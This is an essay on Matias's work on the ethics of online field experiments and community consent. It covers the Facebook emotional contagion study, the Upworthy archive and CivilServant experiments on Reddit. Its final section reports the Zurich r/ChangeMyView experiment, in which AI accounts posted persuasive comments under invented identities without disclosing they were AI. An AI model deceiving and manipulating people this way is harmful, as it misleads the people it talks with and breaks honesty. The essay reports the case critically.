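# J. Nathan Matias on the ethics of online experiments and community consent

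## The Facebook emotional contagion study and the questions it raised

J. Nathan Matias is a social scientist at Cornell University who studies how people behave in settings shaped by algorithms. He founded the Citizens and Technology Lab (CAT Lab), which runs experiments with online communities. One study tested whether posting a forum's rules in science discussions prevents problems there. In another, volunteers thanked thousands of Wikipedia editors so the lab could measure the effects. On his website, Matias describes this as working "alongside the public". Such experiments affect people who may never have heard of the researcher. Matias and various co-authors have written for years about what could justify these experiments, who should approve them and what participants should be told. Much of that writing goes back to a dispute that began in June 2014 over an experiment on Facebook.

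### Experiments, consent and review

A field experiment changes something in people's ordinary surroundings, usually at random, and measures what follows. If chance alone decides who gets the change, any later difference between the groups that is larger than luck would produce must come from the change itself and not from the kind of people who received it. Internet companies constantly run field experiments, known as A/B tests. Felten (2015) defines an A/B test as one in which a company divides its users at random into groups, shows each group different content or functions, records the responses and looks for statistically significant differences. This definition covers both a trial of two button colours and a trial that alters which of their friends' troubles people read about. Much of the later argument was about whether those are really the same activity.

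Universities in the United States work under different rules. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule require an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it starts and weighs the risks against the benefits. The board normally expects informed consent, meaning that people agree beforehand to take part, knowing what the study involves. It can waive consent under conditions that Zong (2018) gives in *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments*, a Princeton thesis that Matias co-advised: the study must carry minimal risk (no more than people meet in daily life or a routine examination), asking everyone must be impractical, and a debriefing must follow.

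In a debriefing, researchers tell participants after a study that they were in it, what the researchers did and what data they kept, and usually give them a chance to withdraw. Psychologists have long used debriefing to clear up deceptions in laboratory studies, where participants at least knew they were in an experiment. People in online experiments often don't know that. Zong introduced the term "non-consented research" for studies in which researchers don't lie to participants but include them without asking, so they may never find out.

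### What Facebook changed

Facebook's News Feed has never shown people everything their friends post. In *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) cite company figures according to which an algorithm picked roughly 300 items out of an average of 1,500. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered that selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English.

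Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student when the experiment ran. They wanted to know whether moods pass from person to person through text alone. Some earlier writers had suspected that other people's good news on social media instead makes readers feel worse.

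Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive terms (46.8 per cent of posts did) and as negative if it contained at least one negative term (22.4 per cent). In one experiment Facebook hid some of the positive posts, and in a parallel one some of the negative posts. Each time a person viewed their feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. Each experiment had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts picked without regard to emotion. The experiments needed separate control groups because positive posts were more common. Hiding a tenth of them removed 4.68 per cent of the whole feed, against 2.24 per cent for a tenth of the negative posts. Facebook added nothing to anyone's feed and did not alter private messages, and the hidden posts stayed visible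 on the friends' own pages.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something during the week. Kramer and colleagues measured what share of each person's own words was positive or negative and compared each experimental group with its control.

| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
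| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

People who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 "small", which is ten times the largest value in this study. A more visible side effect was that people whose feeds lost positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words altogether, while those whose feeds lost negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer.

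The experiment shows that people's vocabulary shifted slightly towards what they had been reading, but it is also an inference that their feelings changed. Puschmann and Bozdag note that the word-counting software came out of clinical settings and that its developers first tried it on diaries and similar writing, which is very different from a two-line status update.

Kramer and colleagues argued that even small effects mattered at Facebook's scale. An effect of 0.001, they wrote, would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they pointed to the link between emotion and physical health. It is hard to accept that the effect matters for public health and also defend Facebook on the grounds that it changed each person's week too little to need their permission.

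### Why no board reviewed it in the usual way

The paper dealt with consent in one sentence, which stated that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which every user agrees on joining, "constituting informed consent for this research". The version in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". Facebook changed the policy four months after the experiment, as Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* recounts.

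Cornell held that it had nothing to review. In a statement that *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces, the university explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. Its board had therefore concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research". The Atlantic's 2014 report, *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, adds that Facebook ran the experiment before the board heard of it. Cornell described its researchers' part as initial discussions, analysis of the results and work on the paper, but the paper's own note on contributions credits all three authors with designing the research.

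Cornell may still have read the regulations correctly. Michelle Meyer, a professor who took part in the debate, agreed that federal policy did not require a review, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop academics from using Facebook's data. But Verma called it "a matter of concern" that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. PNAS's own policy asked authors to follow the Common Rule.

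James Grimmelmann, a law professor and persistent critic of the study, saw a danger in this chain of reasonable-sounding answers. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) calls it "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution outsources enough of a study to an unregulated one that the requirements for review and consent no longer apply. The worry holds even if nobody at Cornell or Facebook planned it that way. If the board's reasoning is right, any university researcher with an industry partner can follow the same route.

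### What people objected to

The reaction surprised almost everyone involved. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, cite a poll of Guardian readers in which 84 per cent said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66 per cent were considering closing their accounts. The respondents were self-selected and answered while emotions were high, and the poll doesn't show how many left. The paper's own evidence is more useful for understanding people's reasons. The researchers read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles from American and British outlets and sorted them by theme. Some commenters objected to finding out that Facebook ran experiments, whatever the subject ("At least lab rats get paid in chow"). Others thought the study was no big deal. Commenters rarely gave weight to its possible benefits, although a review board would have had to consider them.

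People repeatedly asked whether their own feeds had been part of the experiment, but they had no way to find out. Hancock received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public, some asking this question, more than two years after the week-long experiment.

In most accounts, the first complaint was the lack of consent. Grimmelmann argues that clicking through terms of service cannot count as informed consent, which requires a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact and a way to decline without penalty. Facebook's users had none of these. AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, a summary of Grimmelmann's article, adds that the users included minors, whose parents were not told either.

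A defender can argue that asking for consent beforehand would have spoiled the experiment, since people who know that someone is adjusting their feed for mood will read and write differently. That argument has some force, but it doesn't justify failing to tell people afterwards. "Standardized debriefings could easily have been given via email or private message," Grimmelmann wrote, and researchers have less and less reason not to do more for participants as technology makes it easier. Facebook had assigned people to groups by user ID, so it could work out whom to contact, and it ran the messaging system. Puschmann and Bozdag report that another critic, Gray, proposed a more generous debriefing, an email with the results and a link to the happy and sad moments each person had missed. Hancock himself came to support notifying people afterwards, with contact details for the researchers or an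 ombudsman. A debriefing could not have undone the week of altered feeds, but it would have answered the question that people kept asking in the comment sections.

The third complaint is harder to resolve with an email. Puschmann and Bozdag found that supporters of the study weighed its drawbacks against its benefits, while critics asked who had made one party the scientist and the other the subject. They concluded that this unequal relationship was more central to the controversy than any effect of the research. The technology researcher danah boyd argued similarly in *Untangling research and practice* that academics focused on missing review boards and consent forms, while people were upset because of a wider discomfort with "big data" and Facebook's ordinary practices.

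Facebook's best defence was that its algorithm already hid most of what users' friends posted, so there was no untouched feed for an experiment to distort. But most users did not know about the filtering. Grimmelmann (2015) observes that some users were shocked to learn how the site worked, while some people in Silicon Valley were shocked that users hadn't known. Grimmelmann adds that companies present every adjustment as an improvement for users, which is hard to reconcile with experiments that serve users only indirectly. The dating site OkCupid provided a blunter example that summer when it disclosed that it had told poorly matched pairs they were 90 per cent compatible to see what they would do.

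Kramer's public explanation had the same ambiguity. The Week's *Facebook admits it may have been toying with your emotions* quotes Kramer as writing that the team wanted to examine the worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and was also concerned that friends' negativity might keep people away from Facebook. Kramer apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, but did not quite apologise for running the study.

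*Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, suggests that the controversy over the study may have led Facebook to set up an ethical review process. It also reports the argument that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them.

### Matias on the rainbow photos

A year later, in June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry, and Facebook offered a tool that laid a rainbow over a user's profile photo. More than a million people used it within hours. Many people took it for another experiment, and some joked that it had to be one. Matias put the question to Facebook for an article in The Atlantic, *Were All Those Rainbow Profile Photos Another Facebook Study?* (2015).

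Matias reports that a Facebook spokesperson denied that the rainbow profile photo tool was an experiment, saying, "Everyone sees the same thing." Two interns had built the tool at a company hackathon. Matias explains that the emotional contagion study, like an earlier Facebook study of voting, varied what randomly chosen users saw, and the rainbow tool did not.

Most of the article, however, is about how a company can do research without running an experiment. Three months earlier, Bogdan State, a Stanford doctoral student, and Lada Adamic, a data scientist at Facebook, had published an analysis of March 2013, when about three million users changed their photos to a red equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. State and Adamic counted how often each person had seen friends make the change before joining in. The likelihood of joining rose with each of the first six exposures and then levelled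 off, whereas repeated exposure to an ordinary meme does not have this cumulative effect. People seemed to want evidence that others were taking part before doing something that might be risky. Matias points out that the data could not show whether friends had influenced one another or had simply been alike to begin with.

Matias argues that Facebook could return to the rainbow photos in the same way, and could also treat the court ruling as a natural experiment. A ruling changes everyone's circumstances at a known moment, so researchers can test causes without changing the product. Matias suggests, for example, that Facebook might examine whether couples with fewer visibly supportive friends were less likely to marry after the ruling.

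The article does not call for consent or debriefing, and Matias plainly thinks the underlying question is worth answering. On this account, changing a photo could take real courage, and it matters whether doing so influences others. Matias also quotes a doctoral student who wrote, when she changed her picture, "This is one Facebook study I want to be included in!" Still, the example shows how much a debate about manipulation can miss. State and Adamic wrote that showing support could lead to anything from a quarrel with friends to a threat to life. A record of who showed support, and how many of their friends had done so first, is arguably more sensitive than a week of missing posts, and Facebook could compile it without changing anyone's feed.

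### Three decisions

Researchers who want to do better than Facebook did in its 2012 experiment must first decide whether to experiment at all, and for whom. Choosing not to experiment is not necessarily safer. A New York Times op-ed excerpted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) attributed the outrage to "a kind of moral illusion", and *The Obligation To Experiment* (Ko, Mou and Matias, 2016) discussed the harm that companies may do when they change a platform without testing the effects.

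The next question is who must consent. Asking hundreds of thousands of people individually is impractical, and a line in the terms of service amounts to asking nobody. Matias and Merry Mou built CivilServant, software that online communities use to test their own policies, partly to address this problem. The last question is what researchers owe participants after collecting the data. Grimmelmann thought a message to participants would have been easy to send, and Jonathan Zong and Matias built Bartleby, software that sends such messages.

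## Deciding whether to experiment, and in whose interest

A review board weighs a study's risks to participants against its expected benefits. In a laboratory, the board mostly considers what the researcher does to the participant. In an online community, much of the danger comes from other members, and a study that protects some members may harm others. Brian Keegan, then at Harvard Business School, and Matias, then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed a way to weigh these risks and benefits in *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* (2015), after Matias had worked with an activist group on online harassment.

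### Who harms whom, and where the researcher stands

Keegan and Matias begin with a community of two groups, in which members of Group B harm members of Group A. Group A might be newcomers or a minority, and Group B long-standing members or people with higher status. A diagram of this community has one arrow, showing risk from B to A. A researcher, who may also manage the community, adds more arrows, each showing a risk or a benefit from one party to another. They use these arrows to compare five roles.

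| Role | What the researcher does | Who bears new risk | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Shames or bans members of B | B | A, if the deterrent works |
| Observer | Watches, interviews or collects data | Almost nobody | The researcher, who gives little back |
| Engineer | Builds tools for A, such as filters for abusive messages | A | A |
| Scientist | Tries a treatment on B and measures both groups' behaviour | B | The researcher |
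| Activist | Builds tools for A and acts against B | B, and the researcher if B retaliates | A and the researcher |

Suppose that regulars on a gaming forum abuse newcomers who ask basic questions. A researcher could download a year of posts and work out which questions attract the most abuse, often without anyone's consent, because the posts are public or the site has already stored them. The researcher would get a publication, but the study would give the newcomers, at best, an accurate description of the abuse and would not reduce it.

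A scientist could instead randomly choose half of the regulars whom moderators have caught abusing newcomers and make them wait an hour between posts for a month. If the delayed half behaves better than the other half, the delay works. The regulars bear a risk that the observer never imposed, and a few of them will be included because a moderator made a mistake. The diagram shows no new risk to newcomers, but some regulars may blame them and behave worse. Keegan and Matias count retaliation among the possible results of intervening.

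The observer seems gentler in this example, but at the end of the year nobody knows how to stop the abuse. Keegan and Matias therefore deny that observational studies are "necessarily more ethical" than experiments just because they interfere less. They think managers have a duty to find out what causes harm and reduce it, and observation alone is poor at establishing causes. They also criticize researchers who treat observational designs as exempt from scrutiny by definition, or who say only that federal rules don't cover their work. Keegan and Matias reject only an automatic ranking of methods, so a particular experiment on the gaming forum could still be a bad idea.

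Keegan and Matias also want researchers to decide what change they hope for. They might want B to leave A alone, or the two groups to reconcile. This affects what is worth measuring. A count of abusive posts would also fall if the newcomers gave up and left.

Keegan and Matias call the diagram simplistic in many of its assumptions. Its arrows don't show how large an effect is, so an hour's delay looks the same as a permanent ban. It shows that the regulars bear the risk of the experiment, but not how many wrongly delayed regulars would be too many, which a review board has to judge. Someone must also sort the members into A and B before drawing it, and in a real quarrel both sides may think they are A.

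Keegan and Matias describe two obligations that conflict. Managers hold a privileged position and should always obtain informed consent, but they should also study the effects of features they introduce, because otherwise they have less evidence on which to act ethically. Keegan and Matias concede that A/B tests are so frequent and pervasive that users generally cannot give informed consent to them, and they don't say which obligation should take priority.

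### The case for testing

For the second obligation, Keegan and Matias cite Michelle Meyer, who wrote the "moral illusion" op-ed with Christopher Chabris. Meyer explains the argument in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) using the example of a company pension scheme. A chief executive suspects that some employees save too little and so miss out on money the company would add. She has a hunch that they would save more if the annual letter told them what colleagues their age were saving.

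The executive could put this information in everyone's letter, but savings might then rise or fall for many reasons, and she would never know whether the letter had helped or done harm. She could find out by putting it in half the letters, chosen at random, though she could not warn employees about the comparison without changing how they behaved. Meyer reasons that if the executive may send everybody the old letter, and may equally send everybody the new one, then choosing at random who gets which should not cause outrage. Meyer calls the tendency to object to the test, but not to the untested policy, the "A/B illusion". She adds that nobody can give informed consent to the untested policy either, since its effects are unknown.

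Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests that examine how a practice affects the people who have to live with it. Asking for consent must also threaten the validity of the results; inconvenience is not enough to justify skipping it. In a later chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018), Meyer adds that random assignment is normally unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one group will do worse, and that it normally violates people's autonomy only if they had a right to make the choice themselves outside the experiment.

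The argument that the coin toss is innocent depends on the company being entitled to impose either option on everyone. People who were upset to learn of Facebook's ordinary filtering would not have accepted that premise. Mary Gray, another critic, answered the op-ed by saying that experiments are "not so awesome" for people on the wrong end of them. Meyer replied that if a group is vulnerable, we should worry just as much about untested policies imposed on it. That seems right, but it is at least as good a reason to limit what companies may impose as it is to test their policies.

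The legal scholar Ryan Calo raised a different problem: firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of people. Meyer's chapter gives an example. Gary Loveman, an economist who ran the casino company Caesars Entertainment, wondered whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7 per cent of the money they put in instead of 5. He calculated that a person would need to play for about forty hours to be confident of the difference. He put otherwise identical machines of both kinds on the casino floor. Customers used them equally often, so gross profit on the 7 per cent machines was 40 per cent higher. Caesars adopted the higher rate throughout its casinos and made more than $300 million from the change over a decade.

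Meyer argues that company tests do not all serve customers equally well, and that a price does not become unethical because a company discovered it by experiment. Still, the experiment showed Caesars, as a hunch could not have, that it could take more from its customers without driving them away, and the evidence came from those customers. Companies run tests like this routinely. By 2016, according to the same chapter, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a Facebook user was a subject in about ten at any moment.

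Matias shares Meyer's starting point, that managers have a duty to find out what causes harm. He and Keegan cite her on this, and he co-wrote *The Obligation to Experiment*, a 2016 essay, with Ko and others. An obligation to test does not settle who should run the test, and Matias and Meyer disagree about that.

Meyer leaves the company in charge of the experiment and adds safeguards. She favours debriefing and prior review by people with less at stake, including some from outside the company. If a test without consent produces important results and the company decides not to act on them, she thinks it may have to publish them so that customers can decide for themselves. She praises Riot Games, which makes the online game League of Legends, for running randomised tests of ways to reduce harassment among players and for being unusually open about them. She does not think the company could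 have obtained informed consent for most of these tests.

In 2016 Matias and his colleagues worked with r/science, a Reddit discussion forum run by more than 1,200 volunteers, to test ways of preventing harassment. In a published conversation with Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, Matias says that they worked independently of Reddit and tested ideas that came from the community, and that these reduced harassment by eight percentage points. In *CivilServant*, the paper that presents their software, Matias and Mou (2018) acknowledge a tension between experiments and democratic values. Giving the community control does not remove that tension, since the volunteers are a tiny part of r/science's readership, but it does mean that people who use the forum decide what is worth finding out.

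It also restricts what anyone can find out. Moderators can change a forum's rules but not the code that ranks posts across a whole platform. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments Are the Best Kind of Transparency* goes further, stating that academics, regulators and civil society have no reliable way to run experiments on platforms. The r/science test is an exception only because the moderators already controlled what it tested.

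### What separates public-interest research from company tests

Public-interest research, as Matias practises it, is meant to serve the public or a community and is independent of the company whose platform it studies. His argument for independence is about trust, so it would hold even if every company scientist were honest and a careful company experiment could produce the same numbers. *Why We Need Industry-Independent Research on Tech & Society* (Matias, 2020) starts with a study that encouraged people to go on eating as much red meat as they liked. Its lead author had not disclosed receiving money from the beef industry. Matias observes that even if the science was good, the claims are now much harder to believe, and he asks whether research on technology has reached the same point.

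The Coalition for Independent Technology Research grew out of a conflict between Facebook and researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts and data access of Laura Edelson and her team at New York University, who had found that extreme, false content drew more engagement on the platform than accurate posts. Researchers who wrote a public letter in protest later formed the Coalition, with Matias as one of its four convenors. Its founding document (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2022) and its manifesto, which Matias wrote with nine others, describe research by journalists, civil society groups and community scientists as well as academics.

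Matias's approach differs most clearly from company testing in who picks the question. The Coalition complains that companies employ large teams of talented researchers but direct them towards profit. Matias's lab holds meetings where communities, researchers, activists and journalists plan studies together. The choice of question also has political consequences. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the usual path to regulation. People suspect a harm, then researchers have to show that the industry's conduct causes it, and then someone has to gather evidence for a remedy. If only the company can run the decisive experiment, it can stop that process at the second step by not running it.

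Control over the results matters for similar reasons. The Coalition commits to making findings freely available, especially to the people they concern, whereas companies typically keep theirs private. Susan Benesch, another convenor, draws a comparison with car safety in an essay on the Coalition's website. A US government agency crash-tests new cars and publishes its procedures and findings. She argues that regulation would work less well if only manufacturers could test cars and they kept the results secret.

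The Common Rule doesn't help much in deciding whether a company should experiment, because it defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An experiment run purely to improve a product falls outside that definition, even if it is otherwise identical to one that qualifies. Meyer notes that Facebook's emotional contagion study would have counted as pure product improvement if the company had written up the results a little differently or never published them. She fears that extending the rule to companies would mostly lead them to keep quiet about their experiments.

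Independent research also needs funding. The Coalition's founders wrote that corporate money had captured the attention of thousands of researchers because there was so little other funding. Its 2025 report, *The State of Independent Technology Research*, suggests that this had not improved. In it, 85 per cent of researchers named funding as a main problem, and 60 per cent had trouble getting the data they needed. Researchers have an interest in saying that their work needs more money, but the figures are at least consistent with the Coalition's complaint.

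The answer is least satisfactory on who can refuse a study. Coalition members want to be able to study a platform without its owner's permission, and the Edelson case shows why. In its founding document, the coalition promises a code of conduct and advance vetting for ethics and privacy, with more scrutiny for riskier projects, but it does not say when participants may decline to take part. Researchers who are independent of a company may still experiment on people without telling them, as University of Zurich researchers did to Reddit users, whereas a community that runs its own test can at least call it off.

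### The Upworthy archive

Matias has also worked with experiments that fail most of these tests. Upworthy, an American media company founded in 2012, became famous for headlines that people found hard to resist clicking. Its writers made several "packages" of headline and image for each article. For each page request, Upworthy's software picked a package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. Editors watched the running totals, stopped the experiment when they felt they had seen enough, and chose a package to publish, not always the one with the most clicks.

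In 2018 Matias, Kevin Munger and Marianne Aubin Le Quéré began working with Upworthy to turn these records into an open archive. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 packages and 538,272,878 assignments of a visitor to a package. A "visitor" is a browser session, so one person may account for many assignments. About 1.5 per cent of the assignments led to a click.

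Opening a page entered these readers in a test, and there is no sign that any of them had consented. Matias and colleagues interviewed seven current and former employees and describe the procedure in detail, including what editors saw on their screens, but they don't mention any notice to readers or any way to decline.

Cornell's review board decided that federal research rules did not govern the archive, because it holds no information about individuals and because Upworthy had run the tests alone, years earlier. The second reason resembles the one Cornell gave for not reviewing the Facebook study, but it is stronger here. Academics had helped design Facebook's experiment. Matias and his colleagues had no part in planning Upworthy's tests, the last of which was three years old when they began, so they could not have used the company to avoid a review.

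A single headline also seems unlikely to do a reader much harm. Any harm came from the accumulation of such headlines. Other publishers copied the style, an Upworthy co-founder apologised in 2015 for having "kind of" broken the internet, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show less content of that sort. A risk assessment for each participant would miss all of this. Keegan and Matias's arrows are better suited to showing these wider effects because they can extend to people outside the experiment.

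Opening the archive let outsiders see the results and ask questions that had never interested Upworthy. The editors had wanted clicks and, according to Matias and colleagues, had no concept of a control group. One research team has since used 22,743 of the tests to show that negative words in headlines attract more readers and positive words fewer, which is useful for anyone who reads the news to know. The company donated the data, and Matias (2024) reports that nobody funded building the archive.

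Openness also allowed an outside scholar to notice in 2023 that some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of visitors in their groups. According to the formal correction, the problem may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 per cent, all from between June 2013 and January 2014. Matias and his colleagues had inspected the code that assigned visitors and found nothing wrong with it. Their best guess is that an outside service, which stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, was showing everyone the same package until its copy expired. They alerted the seven teams that had published causal findings from the archive, and none had to change its conclusions materially. Matias warns that the next archive could "just as easily pollute the scientific record as improve it". He had reason to expect more archives, since a Minnesota law due to take effect in 2025 would require technology companies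 to release their A/B tests.

Such a law can make a company's results public, but it can't give past participants a choice. The Upworthy archive protects readers' privacy by holding no data about individuals, so nobody can use it to tell readers they were in an experiment or to remove their clicks if they object.

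## Getting a community's consent

Researchers can rarely ask everyone on a large online forum for consent. Under community consent, they instead explain their plan to people who speak for the forum and can turn it down. These representatives are usually the forum's moderators, volunteers who set the rules, remove comments and ban people. Matias and his colleagues have worked this way mostly on Reddit, where each forum, or subreddit, has its own moderators.

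### How a CivilServant experiment runs

Matias developed CivilServant for his doctorate at MIT. Ideally, an experiment begins with a question that moderators want answered. In January 2018, about 55 people met at the MIT Media Lab to propose such questions. Roughly 25 of them moderated 60 of the largest communities on the internet. CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet* reports that they proposed 22 kinds of study, on subjects including fact-checking, the mental health of moderators and the behaviour of newcomers. Matias then classified the proposals by their value to the community, to society and to science, to help him plan the software and raise money. The researchers still had a large say in which of the moderators' ideas came first.

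Some moderators had less choice about what to test, because CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, a call for communities to join, offered two ideas from earlier studies: posting a forum's rules at the top of discussions, and encouraging readers to fact-check unreliable news. A community that wanted to take part first talked with the researchers to agree exactly how its experiment would work. It then gave the software permission to post messages and copy the log of moderators' actions. Its moderators had to help interpret the results and keep the research open to members throughout, and they could end the experiment at any time. Princeton's ethics board oversaw the work.

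The software acts through an account. Moderators give this account the access the experiment needs, so they can also revoke that access. Researchers enter the settings in a text file. The program checks the forum at regular intervals, randomly assigns each new post to a treatment or control group, applies the treatment and records what happens next. The researchers then analyse the data and report back to the community.

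Moderators helped shape an experiment on r/worldnews, a forum with more than 14 million subscribers for news from outside the United States. They listed the news sites that readers often reported as unreliable, among them the Daily Mail, the Sun and the New York Post. According to *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023), dozens of community leaders helped form the hypothesis over several months. They suspected that asking readers to fact-check a dubious article would attract more comments, and that Reddit's ranking algorithm might treat those comments as a sign of popularity and rank the article higher.

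CivilServant assigned 1,104 discussions to three groups. One got no message, one got a message asking readers to look for evidence, and one got the same message plus a suggestion to vote down unreliable articles. The suspicion appears to have been wrong. The planned analysis found no clear effect on ranking, but a later exploratory analysis found that the plain fact-checking message lowered articles by as many as 25 places out of 300. MIT's review board had waived informed consent, and Matias says this is why he also sought the community's consent.

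Moderators can also influence the results. The r/science test of posted rules measured bad behaviour by whether moderators removed a newcomer's comment, so the moderators who had approved the experiment could have biased its results. They changed the forum's code so that they couldn't see which discussions carried the rules (Matias, 2016, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*). Both the moderators and MIT's board reviewed the study.

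The software Matias and Mou built was still running in October 2025, when CAT Lab reported that it had supported nearly continuous research for almost a decade. It is free and open-source, and CAT Lab lists eleven projects that have used it. It kept working while platforms restricted many other research tools, but it still depends on the interface a platform offers to outside programs.

### The democratic argument

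Matias has a political reason for asking moderators, as well as the practical one. In his dissertation, *Governing human and machine behavior in an experimenting society* (2017), he argues that the ability to observe people and intervene in their lives is a power to govern them. Anyone who runs large experiments therefore has to ask who should hold that power. Matias wants communities to run so many of their own experiments that the public can use, question and check the results, whereas people commonly think of social experiments as scarce knowledge that strengthens experts.

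He contrasted this with the platforms' own practices. MIT's *Authoritarian and Democratic Data Science in an Experimenting Society* (2017), an announcement of a talk by Matias, describes technology platforms as running hundreds of undisclosed experiments a day on pricing and advertising. It also states that debates about authoritarian uses of statistics, from the 1940s to the 1970s, led to new approaches to evaluating policy.

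Some evidence suggests that communities use what they learn from experiments. Matias and Mou studied two experiments on Reddit and the public discussions of their results. Moderators used the findings in their own work and in setting policy, and other communities and platforms repeated the tests. A moderator who agrees to such an experiment expects to use it to make a decision, so she has a reason to care whether it is well designed.

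However, the democratic argument seems to call for more than moderators' approval, since members of a subreddit usually have no vote on who moderates it. Wikipedia's procedure is more open. When a team wanted to test a new homepage for beginners, each Wikipedia community had to decide whether to join. Typically, someone posted a proposal in a community forum and active members discussed it until they reached consensus, according to *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023). Each community also chose people the team could contact if something went wrong.

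Even this discussion did not include the people in the experiment, who were newcomers and could hardly have joined it before they arrived. The team did not tell the newcomers about the experiment, although they could turn the new features on or off in their settings. The study had no formal ethics review.

### The Reddit feminism study

Matias and Jonathan Zong faced a similar difficulty in a large Reddit community for discussing feminism. Anyone could comment there, including anti-feminists who came to disrupt the conversation. The researchers wanted to test a way of supporting first-time commenters.

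The researchers began with a day-long workshop where community representatives helped choose the general area of research. The researchers and the community then designed the study together over several months. The researchers presented the final design to the community for approval before submitting it to the review boards at Princeton and Cornell. This gave the community a chance to change or reject the plan before either university had endorsed it.

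CivilServant usually randomises discussions, but this experiment randomised people. Each first-time commenter received either a private message or nothing. Several weeks later, the researchers collected data on participants' public activity in the forum and invited them to take a survey. They asked for individual consent to the survey, but they and the community's representatives decided together to rely on debriefing for the message and the observation of public activity.

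The researchers had three reasons for not asking participants for consent beforehand. They couldn't know who would comment for the first time, so they had no list of people to ask. The risks were minimal, short-lived and reversible. And the message was meant to support newcomers, but a consent request would presumably have changed their experience, because it would itself have been a message from a stranger about their first comment. After the study, the researchers tried to contact all 1,342 participants.

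### Whom moderators speak for

One objection to seeking consent from moderators is that they do not speak for everyone in a forum. In *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, Matias (2016) observes that they have to satisfy the platform, their fellow moderators and a community that must accept their authority as legitimate. He also found that members who complain about moderators often call them an oligarchy.

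The feminism community was an especially hard case. The joint design left out anti-feminists who wanted to harm the community, although some participants identified as anti-feminists. Some feminists also felt little connection to the community because they disagreed with what they saw as the moderators' ideology. The people who approved the study therefore belonged to one side of an argument among its participants.

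Zong and Matias reply that anyone who chooses to take part in a forum accepts how it is governed, including an anti-feminist who comments there. They also deny that researchers must respect every aim participants bring. They were not willing to uphold harassment or disruption as aims, and they knew that studying how to protect the community would align them with its moderators. In Keegan and Matias's framework, they were working for the group at risk. Debriefing then gave anyone who disagreed a chance to object and withdraw their data.

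The reply is convincing about harassers, because a study of how to reduce abuse could never run if the abusers had to approve it. But that reason doesn't apply to feminists who merely disliked the moderators' politics and had done nothing to lose their say.

The claim about accepting a forum's governance is weaker. It resembles Facebook's claim that its users had agreed to research by accepting the terms of service. The participants were also first-time commenters, who had had the least chance to learn how the forum worked. Someone may accept that moderators can delete their comments without accepting that moderators can enroll them in an experiment.

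The low stakes probably do more to justify this study than the moderators' authority. The treatment was one private message, intended to help. If it had carried a serious risk, the same approval would not have been enough, even with a chance to withdraw data later. Zong and Matias partly agree, writing that community consent is not sufficient for every study because communities are usually divided.

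Moderators may also have their own interest in the result. In *AppealMod*, researchers worked with the moderators of r/pics to test a new procedure for appealing bans. People in the treatment group had to complete a form before the software would show their messages to the moderators. *AppealMod* (2023) explains that the researchers could not ask users for consent without spoiling the design, so they asked the moderators, on the grounds that moderators represent the community and know what its users prefer. A university board approved the study. Yet the participants were people whom r/pics had banned, and the purpose was to reduce the moderators' workload. Moderators are well placed to judge whether such a test would disrupt their forum, but a banned user would have good reason to want someone other than the moderators to consent on their behalf.

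### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Moderators' approval can still protect people. Researchers from the University of Zurich didn't ask for it before they secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and tested how well the software could persuade people. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to CITI Program, a provider of research ethics training. None disclosed that an AI had written it. The accounts claimed invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

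The university later said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, and the researchers went ahead without telling its moderators.

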